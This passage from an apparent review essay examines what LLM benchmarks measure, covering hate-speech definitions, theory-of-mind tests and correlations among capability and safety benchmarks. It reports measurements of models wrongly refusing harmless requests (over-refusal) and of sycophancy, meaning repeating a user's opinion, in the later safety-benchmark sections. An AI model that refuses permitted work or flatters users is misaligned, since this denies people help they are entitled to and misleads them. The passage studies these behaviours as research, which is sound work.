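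Single elements of the definition had more predictable effects. When the definition excluded attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions, Mistral's error rate fell from 35 to 23 per cent on harmless but hateful-looking HateCheck sentences, but rose from 21 to 29 per cent on hateful sentences with disguised spellings.

The experiment is seriously limited because the gold labels stayed the same when the definition changed. A model that correctly applies the offensive-language definition will flag "You are human garbage" and lose a point on HateCheck. The scores therefore show how a definition affects agreement with one fixed set of labels, but they are weak evidence of how well a model follows the definition.

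This objection doesn't apply to the datasets' own definitions, yet these lowered the score in five of nine cases. The models may have failed to follow them, or the annotators may not have followed them closely. Melis and colleagues also suspect that Llama had seen HateCheck in training, which would inflate its score when it was given no definition. Wording also affects the score. On Measuring Hate Speech, Llama scored 74.2 with one definition and 70.7 with another that had the same elements, a gap as large as many of those between definitions with different elements.

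### From one dataset to another

In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on 36 English datasets and tested it on 17 tasks from nine of them. Its average score was 70.3. When they left the tested dataset out of training, the average was 56.4. The same model without any of this training averaged 50.4.

The 14-point drop overstates the effect of conflicting definitions because several tasks have no counterpart in the other datasets. On the main yes-or-no questions in five datasets, such as whether a post is misogynistic or offensive, the average falls only from 78.2 to 73.2.

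Training on the other datasets helped on 11 tasks and hurt on six. Three of those six ask whether a post is targeted. On HASOC's version, the score fell from 63.4 to 44.0. Edman and colleagues suggest that the datasets' guidelines or collection methods differ, since 51 per cent of HatEval's training posts count as targeted, compared with 85 and 88 per cent in the other two datasets. They haven't tested which difference is responsible.

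### Moderation systems that disagree

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran seven moderation systems on the same 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. They gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, to find out what each would treat as hateful. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for a moderation tool from Mistral.

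Average scores can differ between systems even if their definitions of hate speech don't, because each company's scale means something different. The scores for positive sentences are stronger evidence of different definitions. Mistral's tool scored praise of white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.02 to 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes treat these sentences as harmless, but someone who counts support for racist groups as hate speech would agree with Mistral's scores. Sentences that call Black people "great" but refer to them with a slur scored between 0.86 and 1.00 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and between 0.02 and 0.14 with OpenAI's tool.

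Moderation tools also make mistakes that count as errors under any of these definitions. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) finds that commercial tools rely too heavily on words that name groups, so they flag harmless mentions of those groups and miss hate speech that avoids those words.

The systems in both studies are fairly old, but newer models still depart from benchmark definitions. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models in September 2026, including DeepSeek Flash and Hy4 Preview. All four scored above 0.95 on HateCheck (the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful items). They all got the same 26 items wrong; if their errors were independent, they would have shared about three. In 24 of the 26, the text is abusive but does not target a protected group, such as "You are human garbage". The models apply a broader definition of hate speech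 than HateCheck does, but they still score high because such items are a small part of the test.

Wang and Song also compared sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. It classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Either label is defensible, but only if the model applies it to both versions. Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced the gap to 6.7 points, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

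For immigrants, HateCheck's definition widened Hy4's gap from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status. Hy4 let 13 more sentences pass, and the reason in its output was this omission. But HateCheck's gold labels treat immigrants as protected, so a model loses points on these items for applying the definition literally.

### Annotators' own views or one set of rules

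Annotators disagree about hate speech, as they do about inferences, and dataset makers have to decide how to handle the disagreement. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two approaches. Annotators give their own views under descriptive guidelines, and apply a single view spelled out in the guidelines under prescriptive ones.

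Descriptive labels work like a survey. They can show, for instance, that people in different countries disagree about sexually explicit posts but agree about support for mass murder. They can also help estimate how many users would accept a moderation decision. But a survey needs many respondents, and one study that Röttger and colleagues cite had 641 annotators for 15 texts. Reducing such labels to a majority vote discards the differences in opinion that the survey was meant to measure.

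Researchers can use prescriptive labels to measure how well a model applies a particular policy. Disagreement among annotators means that someone made a mistake or that the guidelines are unclear, and the dataset's makers can fix either problem.

Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts with three groups of 20 annotators. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

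| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel the post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People in the third group agreed with each other no more than people in the first did, and largely on the same posts. This suggests that people given only a short definition fall back on their own views. The detailed guidelines could still be wrong despite the high agreement, because 20 people can apply a bad rule consistently.

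According to Röttger and colleagues, most dataset makers have chosen neither the descriptive nor the prescriptive approach. If two of three annotators call "All poor people are stupid" hateful, the disagreement in a descriptive dataset is evidence of differing opinions. In a prescriptive dataset, it means that at least one annotator made a mistake or the guidelines need work. If the makers gave only a short definition, nobody can tell which explanation applies, and a model's score on these labels measures neither its grasp of public opinion nor its ability to follow a policy. Even careful makers rarely record which rule each label was based on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes having annotators record it.

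### One definition or several

A platform that removes posts needs a single definition it can enforce. Users can then look up the rule and challenge it, and they have reason to expect the same decision for the same post. The rule can be very long (Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines in 2021). *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) describes a system that retrieves passages from a written policy and judges each post against them, so its decisions refer to a text that people can read. Researchers also have reason to want fewer definitions, because they can't compare models across datasets whose labels mean different things.

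A single definition for everyone is harder to justify. Röttger and colleagues warn that whoever picks it may ignore the views of marginalised people. Bäumler and colleagues add that lists of protected groups are often specific to a culture and that new targets emerge. A benchmark for German prosecutors and one for an American platform should label some posts differently. It seems better to name the policy each one tests than to present both as measures of hate speech in general.

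Berezin and colleagues go further and argue that toxicity isn't a property of texts. The same slur can be an insult from a stranger and a sign of solidarity between friends, so they would measure whether a particular audience sees a violation of its norms and feels stress as a result. A post celebrating a gay wedding could then be toxic for readers who disapprove of it. Berezin and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by separating the measurement from the decision to enforce a rule. But if they are right about what toxicity is, no benchmark of isolated texts can measure it, however precise its guidelines.

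## What counts as theory of mind

A moderator who judges a post by its effect on an audience has to work out what other people know, want and feel. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, or mentalising. The term "theory of mind" dates from 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others.

The standard test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, checks whether someone can attribute a false belief to another person. The best-known version is the Sally-Anne task from 1985. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes the task with a story in which Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. The experimenter asks where the sandwich is and where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "on the table" to the second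 question seems to have distinguished Sally's belief from the facts.

Psychologists were arguing about what this test measures long before anyone gave it to a language model. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) list several criticisms in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. The test requires skills other than mentalising, and its scores agree poorly with other measures of the same ability. Some critics doubt that theory of mind is a single coherent ability. Children who fail the usual version may pass a simpler one, so the age at which the ability seems to appear depends on the version used.

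Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. He concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the tests don't measure it. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to such tasks. In the original version of one, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on an opaque bag of popcorn, so she thinks it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that Sam could see the popcorn, but models that had passed the original still answered "chocolate". People also do worse on altered tasks like this, though not as badly as the models did.

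### The same answers or the same reasoning

Hu and colleagues think these findings conflict mainly because researchers use different definitions. Suppose a person sees an action $A$ and infers a mental state $M = f(A)$, while a model infers $M' = f'(A)$. Under one definition, the model has theory of mind if its answers match people's, so that $M = M'$. Under the other, it must also reach them by the same kind of computation, so that $f = f'$. Most positive claims rely on the first definition and most negative ones on the second.

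Their analogy is the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. If the animal touches its own forehead, researchers take this as a sign that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot would pass the test without recognising itself.

Hu and colleagues prefer the second definition, but it is harder to apply because psychologists don't agree on what $f$ is. People may reason backwards from actions using a theory of how beliefs cause them, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or infer a mental state directly from visible cues. If the last account is right, a model that relies on surface cues could work more like people do than it appears to.

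A model's mistakes can be evidence of how it computes its answers. Rivière and colleagues tested Olmo2 13B, an open model, on 192 short stories in which one character moves an object and another either sees this or doesn't. The model was more likely to choose the old location after "Dave thinks the book is in the" than after "Dave looks for the book in the", even when Dave had seen the move. Its answers about the character who moved the object also shifted with what the other character knew, although the mover always knows where the object is. A reader who kept track of each character's knowledge separately wouldn't make the second mistake. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) combines behavioural tests with causal experiments on a model's internal mechanisms.

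### Playing against someone who always chooses Rock

The second dispute is about what a model should be able to do with its inferences. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) defines literal theory of mind as the ability to predict others' behaviour, and includes questions about beliefs and emotions under this heading. It defines functional theory of mind as the ability to adapt to others by responding rationally to what they do. Psychologists can usually assume that a person who predicts well will act on the prediction, but Riemer and colleagues argue against assuming this about a language model.

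This is a disagreement about the construct, because even a flawless set of Sally-Anne questions wouldn't satisfy them. They measure the literal ability as the percentage of a partner's moves that a model predicts correctly, and the functional ability as regret,

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^* - r_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the model's reward in round $t$ and $r_t^*$ is the reward of the best possible player against the same partner. Lower regret is better.

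Their simplest game is Rock, Paper, Scissors, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. If the partner plays Rock in all 100 rounds, the model correctly predicts Rock every time after the first few. But it still plays Rock, Paper and Scissors about equally often itself. Over three typical rounds it ties, wins and loses, for a total of 0 points. Playing Paper each time would have earned 3, so its regret is 1 point per round. An even mix is the safest strategy against an opponent who might do anything, but it makes no sense against one who always plays Rock.

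In the experiments, the partner repeated one randomly chosen move for 100 rounds. The third column below gives the regret per round that each player would have had by playing the best response to its own predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
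| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama 2 predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but still played about as badly as someone choosing at random. The distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, played far better than its prediction accuracy would suggest. It did much worse against partners that reacted to its moves, with a regret of 0.906. Riemer and colleagues conclude that being able to predict a partner doesn't imply being able to play well with it, or the reverse.

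The prediction scores depend on task format, as scores on Winograd schemas did. Mixtral's accuracy was 96.7 per cent when the researchers read its prediction from next-word probabilities, but 33.5 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

The learning program in the first row does little more than tally past moves and rewards. By the regret measure, it has better functional theory of mind than nearly every language model in the study. Riemer and colleagues accept such results because they want to define the ability by the problem it solves, not by how a system solves it. Someone who shares Hu and colleagues' preference would say the program has no theory of mind. The two disputes are therefore separate, and a benchmark's makers have to take a position on both.

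### When there is nothing left to predict

High regret may have causes other than weak mind-reading. As a control, Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B its partner's actual next move. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, its regret fell from 0.444 with a plain question to 0.238, still well above the learning program's 0.083. Its regret was slightly lower, at 0.213, when it reasoned step by step without being told the move. In the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, its regret when told the move was 1.343, compared with 0.211 for the program.

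Riemer and colleagues present this as evidence that the functional gap is persistent. But a player who knows the partner's next move doesn't need to predict it, so the remaining regret must have another cause. They suspect that the model struggles to reason over a long record of past rounds and a table of payoffs. In one version of Rock, Paper, Scissors, removing the payoff table lowered regret from 0.153 to 0.103. At least some of the regret scored as poor theory of mind is therefore due to poor decision-making.

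They would reply that the cause hardly matters to someone deciding whether to let a model act on its own. That is a good reason to measure regret before deployment, but a weaker one for calling the result theory of mind. They also concede that literal ability is enough when people only want a model's predictions and will make the decisions themselves.

### Where predicting someone's behaviour belongs

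Other researchers divide the two abilities differently. *SimpleToM* (2024) separates "explicit" theory of mind, recognising what a character knows, from "applied" theory of mind, which includes predicting what the character will do. Suppose a sealed carton of milk has gone sour and Ben takes it to the till. The explicit question is whether Ben knows the milk is sour, and the applied question is whether he will pay for it. In DialToM, a 2026 benchmark of real conversations, predicting what someone will say next is the "functional" task.

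| Question | Riemer and colleagues | *SimpleToM* | DialToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the other person believe? | Literal | Explicit | Literal |
| What will the other person do? | Literal | Applied | Functional |
| What should I do in response? | Functional | Not tested | Not tested |

A model that predicts behaviour well but responds to it poorly would do well on DialToM's functional task and badly on Riemer and colleagues' games.

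The gap between the first two rows is large on *SimpleToM*. GPT-5 and several other leading models of their time scored above 95 per cent on questions about what characters know, but GPT-5 was among those that did at least 30 per cent worse on questions about what they do. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) examined a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, more closely. It scored 99.4 per cent on knowledge, 28.9 on behaviour and 26.2 on judging whether the behaviour was reasonable. The average, 51.5, is far from all three scores. Each question has two options, so a score of 28.9 means the model usually picked the wrong one.

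Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its behaviour score to 63.2 per cent, so it had evidently been failing to use information it could state when asked. But 63.2 is still poor, because guessing would yield 50 per cent. Worked examples raised the behaviour score to 66.0 but lowered the judgement score to 14.0. The gap also varies by benchmark. On one of the three other benchmarks Saxena and colleagues used, it was between −0.8 and 8.5 points, so results from *SimpleToM* alone may exaggerate it.

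### Household tasks with private information

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic setting to test whether models can act on what their partners know. Two to four agents, all run by the same type of model, work in a simulated house. Each has private information, can't enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. One agent may know which kitchen cabinet a picture frame belongs in but be barred from the kitchen, while another can enter the kitchen but doesn't know which cabinet.

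The functional score measures whether the agents solve a task, meaning that every object is in the right place or state at the end. The literal score measures how well they then answer questions about what their partners know in the same task. Juneja and colleagues ran each task three times on seven leading models. On the hard half of the benchmark, no model solved any task in all three runs, so all seven had a functional score of 0.0 per cent. Their literal scores averaged 45.0 per cent.

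These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first requires three successes in a row and the second is an average over single runs, but the gap is large by either standard. The average functional score was 5.2 per cent for single runs. If the literal questions must also be answered correctly in all three runs, the average literal score falls to 16.4 per cent.

The table gives the single-run percentages for both halves of the benchmark. Some runs are missing for the models marked with asterisks, and Juneja and colleagues counted these missing runs as failures.

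| Model | Standard: solved | Standard: questions right | Hard: solved | Hard: questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi K2.5* | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini* | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2* | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

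On the standard half, only o3 and GPT-5.4 mini were better at answering the questions than at solving the tasks. Both Gemini models were clearly better at the tasks. Every model answered more questions correctly on the "hard" half than on the standard half.

Juneja and colleagues' choice of tasks probably explains part of this. An AI agent wrote the tasks, and most of the examples it was given were tasks that leading models had failed. The hard half had the larger share of those failures. According to an appendix, the pipeline normally accepted a task only if the target model failed it under the usual conditions. Selecting tasks that models fail lowers the functional score, but nothing in the process lowers the literal score in the same way. The hard half is therefore good evidence that there are tasks on which models know something and fail to act on it, but the size of its gap is weak evidence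 of how often this happens.

The sample is also smaller than it seems, because the published percentages and error margins imply that each model attempted only 40 of the 150 tasks in each half. Gemini Pro's 6.7 per cent on the hard half is then eight solved runs out of 120, each on a different task.

### Weak mind-reading or weak planning

An agent in the simulated house could fail because it can't find the cabinet. To rule this out, Juneja and colleagues first ran each task with all private information made public, and rejected the task if the agents still failed. Without this check, 51 per cent of the generated tasks would have been unsolvable even with full information. They conclude that the remaining failures reflect theory of mind.

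That doesn't quite follow, because making everything public removes several difficulties. The agents no longer have to work out what their partners don't know, but they also no longer have to decide what to say first, save messages for later or pass information along a chain. An agent could understand what everyone knows and still be bad at those last three tasks. A model weaker than the one used for the check might also have trouble moving around the house, and Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that future work should separate these skills better for weaker models.

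They examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to breakdowns in "epistemic coordination". Their examples show how broad this term is. In one, an agent knew the right cabinet but worked on other jobs for 15 turns before telling anyone. By then, a partner had guessed and the frame was in the wrong place. The agent may not have realised that its partners lacked the information, or it may have realised and delayed telling them. In another, an agent that could message only one partner tried twice to reach someone else. Recognising this explicit restriction requires no insight into anyone's beliefs.

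In eight of the 40 cases, an agent did its physical job but never told a teammate who needed to know. The functional score measures only the state of the house, so this omission affects the score only when the teammate needs the information to act.

Researchers could adapt Riemer and colleagues' control by giving each agent an accurate, up-to-date list of what its partners know, without advice on what to do about it. If the agents still failed, the problem would be planning. Juneja and colleagues don't give agents the planning program that checks whether tasks are solvable. The program has access to every agent's secrets, so an agent could use it to look up what a partner knows and skip the reasoning they want to test. Withholding the program makes sense in the benchmark itself, but the same information would be useful in a control condition.

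The closest result comes from relaxing a rule for how tasks are written. When the private information could include instructions about whom to tell and what to pass on, the average pass rate rose from 26.7 to 43.5 per cent. The instructions seem to help, but they supply both a plan and a hint about who lacks the information, and the two pass rates come from different sets of tasks.

### Forecasting a conversation

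*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) builds two tasks from real conversations in counselling, emotional support and charity fundraising. In the literal task, a model reads an excerpt and chooses the option that best describes a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. In the functional task, the model gets only a written profile of those six states, without the conversation, and chooses which of four continuations fits. Withholding the conversation prevents models from choosing a continuation just because it stays on topic.

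These are the percentage scores for the counselling conversations. In the easy version of the functional task, the wrong options come from unrelated conversations. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Literal | Functional | Functional, easy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.7 | 83.1 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5 | 38.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-5 | 93.5 | 14.7 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1 | 5.9 | 91.2 |

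The easy version shows that the models can follow the format and connect a profile with a conversation, so something else must explain their low scores on the ordinary version. A model that couldn't use the profile at all would score about 25 per cent. GPT-4.1 scored far below that, so something about the wrong options must have led it to choose them. GPT-4o wrote those options to resemble the right one, and some may fit the profile just as well. The professional verifiers had trouble too, and after they checked 400 functional items from counselling, Yadav and colleagues could keep only 136.

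The paper's main defence of the task is that a professional counsellor got 20 out of 20 items right. One of its authors got 16, as did Gemini 3 Pro. This is decent evidence that the retained items have defensible answers, although 20 items from one type of conversation is a small sample.

They also gave Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning to a weaker model, Mistral 24B, which raised its score from 5.9 to 60.0 per cent. GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7.0. Yadav and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemini reasons well about mental states and that other models can use its reasoning. But they removed only references to the answer options, such as "Option A", and left in the steps where Gemini rejects wrong answers, so Mistral may largely have taken the answer from Gemini's text.

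The literal scores are also odd, because untrained crowdworkers got only 24 to 32 per cent right, close to guessing, while most models scored above 80 per cent. Yadav and colleagues attribute the crowdworkers' low scores to difficult dialogues and lapses in concentration. Whatever the reason, the models' answers match labels that GPT-4o proposed and professionals approved. One of Hu and colleagues' definitions would require models to match the answers of ordinary people, which these models don't do.

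### A game with a single move

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game that requires action but almost no planning. Two copies of a model each get a profession and the same four words, and must pick the same word without communicating. Suppose one is a chef, the other a gardener, and the words are "oven", "spade", "herb" and "day". If both know both professions, "herb" is the natural choice because it suits both. If only the chef knows both, the gardener has no reason to think of "oven" or "herb", so the chef should choose "spade". If neither knows the other's profession, the best choice is "day", a common word unrelated to either.

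Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two conditions. In the third, it struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models, which were smaller, succeeded in only about 20 to 30 per cent of games in the second condition. Rocca and colleagues classified the errors in the models' written reasoning and found that the models failed mainly because of mistakes about who knew what, rather than mistakes about the rules or strategy.

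This is better evidence of weak mind-reading in the smaller models than EnactToM provides, because there are few other ways to fail. It also suggests that at least one leading model can act on what a partner doesn't know when the action is simple. If so, much of the Gemini models' trouble in the simulated house may come from planning and communication. The evidence is limited, though, because there were only ten sets of words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote them and classified the errors. Two copies of one model may also agree because they share habits, which would help less with a human partner.

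## Audits of many benchmarks at once

Researchers have built benchmarks for many disputed abilities besides theory of mind. To find out how common such disputes are, Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmark papers from six leading machine learning and NLP conferences. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles for "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model", and found 2,189 matches. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522, then 29 experts read those and kept 445.

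One expert per paper filled in a long questionnaire. The experts found that 78.2 per cent of the papers defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, and that 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is a typical case. Contested phenomena may be more common in papers without a definition, since across all papers the experts marked 225 phenomena as contested and 203 as widely agreed. Only 35.2 per cent of the papers compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar phenomena.

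These percentages are less reliable than they look. Two experts independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and Bean and colleagues measured their agreement with a version of kappa that assumes guesses are spread evenly over the possible answers. Kappa averaged 0.524 over 30 questions, which is moderate agreement. But the experts evidently disagreed about what counts as a definition. They agreed on whether a paper defined its phenomenon at all only 53.7 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Kappa was 0.073 for that question and 0.317 for whether the definition was contested.

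A review of papers also can't show whether two benchmarks with the same label measure the same thing. Finding out requires running the same models on both.

### Crossing concepts with methods

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the 17 capability benchmarks under four concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and the 39 safety benchmarks under seven (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias). They had to assign many of these labels themselves because benchmark makers describe their targets in so many ways. For example, they put a benchmark described as testing "safety discrimination capabilities" and another described as testing "content safety" under safety detection.

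Their approach adapts the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. A researcher measures several traits, each with several methods, and calculates the correlation between every pair of measurements. The table shows two hypothetical outcomes for a study that measures two traits, reasoning and refusal, each with multiple-choice questions and written answers.

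| Pair of tests | Trait | Method | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by multiple choice, reasoning by written answer | Same | Different | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reasoning by multiple choice, refusal by multiple choice | Different | Same | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning by multiple choice, refusal by written answer | Different | Different | 0.1 | 0.1 |

One possible outcome is that tests of the same trait agree even when their methods differ (convergent validity), while tests of different traits do not agree (discriminant validity). Another is that the scores mostly reflect how well a model handles the multiple-choice format.

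Nobody designed the existing benchmarks to fill such a table, so Desai and colleagues compared whole groups. For every pair of benchmarks they computed Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $i$, and $n$ models have no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

With four models, if the first two swap places and so do the last two, the squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho$ is 0.6. Desai and colleagues then averaged $\rho$ separately over pairs that share a concept and pairs that don't. The idea resembles the concurrence that Sun and colleagues used for compositional splits.

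They first dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. On four, the best model scored hardly better than the median one. On the other four, the ranking depended on output format. One of these, bAbI, has a measurement flaw regardless of what one thinks it should measure. Models were told to answer in a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 items ask for a two-step route such as "west north". A model that followed the instruction could not get these items right, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

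### One trait or two

A total score can hide differences between items, so Desai and colleagues also compared 37 of the remaining 48 benchmarks item by item. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a trait for each test-taker and a difficulty for each item. For a pair of benchmarks A and B, they fitted two equations. The first gives each model $m$ a single trait $\theta_m$ for both benchmarks:

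$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}},$$

where $b_i$ is the difficulty of item $i$. The second has the same form but gives the model one trait, $\theta_m^A$, for items from A and another, $\theta_m^B$, for items from B.

Suppose every item has difficulty 0 and a model has a trait of 2 on A and −2 on B. With separate traits, the equation predicts that the model gets 88 per cent of A's items right and 12 per cent of B's. A single trait would have to be near 0, which predicts about 50 per cent on both, far from either figure. If the model's trait is about the same on A and B, a single trait predicts its results about as well as two.

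They tested which equation predicts better by holding out a fifth of the answers and computing each equation's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table gives the average gain in AUC from using separate traits.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
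| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

The case for treating two benchmarks as measures of separate traits is stronger when they share a safety concept than when they share a capability. Rank correlations between benchmarks of the same concept also point this way, as they are on average 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety. Many pairs of benchmarks for refusal, safety detection or bias have correlations near or below zero.

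Reasoning benchmarks correlate with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as they do with each other, so one could not distinguish the two kinds from the rankings alone. Except for summarisation, benchmarks of different capabilities correlated just as strongly as benchmarks of the same capability.

Refusal and over-refusal are clearly distinct. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, while over-refusal benchmarks test whether it wrongly declines harmless ones, such as those that only sound dangerous. When higher scores are better on both, the average correlation between the two types of benchmark is −0.42.

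The gain of 0.062 is weaker evidence of two distinct traits than it seems. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on refusal but fails on over-refusal, so a single trait, general caution, would push the two scores in opposite directions. The single-trait equation can't represent this because, in it, a higher trait value always means more correct answers. Desai and colleagues flipped the scores of privacy and unsafe behaviour benchmarks for this reason before comparing them with capability benchmarks, but they don't describe doing so here. Still, a correlation of −0.42 is far from −1, so caution alone doesn't explain both scores.

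The main patterns hold for newer models. Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately on models released before October 2024 and on later ones, and the difference in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger for the later models (0.38) than for the earlier ones (0.21).

### Format against concept

Several bias benchmarks score gender and race separately, so they offer a natural version of Campbell and Fiske's design. If gender bias is a coherent property, gender scores from different benchmarks should agree. But gender and race scores from the same benchmark agreed far more closely than gender scores from different benchmarks did, by 0.72 on average. The scores seem to depend more on a benchmark's design than on bias against a particular group.

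Desai and colleagues also tested whether score format predicts agreement between benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal into three formats: multiple choice, written answers that must match a stored answer, and written answers graded by a language model. They predicted the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept fell to −0.058.

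The second pair of figures is hard to interpret because the regression can't properly separate the effect of model grading from the effect of testing refusal. Every model-graded benchmark in this comparison is a refusal benchmark, and only one refusal benchmark, SGBench's multiple-choice version, has another format. That version does group with other multiple-choice benchmarks rather than with the rest of the refusal benchmarks, but choosing between two options is arguably a different ability from declining a request. The three-way comparison is less affected because reasoning benchmarks come in two formats. The bias results are better evidence that design matters.

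### What BBQ measures

In BBQ, a widely used benchmark of social bias, a model might read only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and then be asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased one that reasons poorly. Other versions of the questions include enough information to answer. If the passage added that Maria had won a weightlifting contest, the correct answer would be Maria.

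Desai and colleagues found that the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters in practice because OpenAI's release documents for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported BBQ accuracy and no other bias benchmark.

Desai and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch for DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, whose ranking of models is closer to that of knowledge benchmarks. In it, a model predicts from a person's age, education, race and gender whether they earn more than 50,000 dollars a year, and the score depends on how much the predictions differ between groups. A model that knows how unequal incomes are may predict larger differences and score worse. But Desai and colleagues chose to test this benchmark because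 it already stood out in their correlations, so the significance level overstates the evidence. They had an independent reason to suspect BBQ, because Ryan Burnell and colleagues had found in 2023, with other data, that it correlates with reasoning.

### General capability

Reasoning benchmarks may also correlate with almost every other benchmark because better models score higher on almost all of them. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and extracted the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. They used each model's value on this component as its capability score and correlated these values with the models' safety scores.

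| Benchmark | Intended target | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, enough information | Comparison for the ambiguous version | 0.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

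A higher score means better safety on every benchmark in the table, so more capable models did worse on the last three. For comparison, two capability benchmarks correlated at 0.675 on average. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for cases where a developer presents greater capability as progress on safety, and they warn that the benchmarks at the top of the table make this easy.

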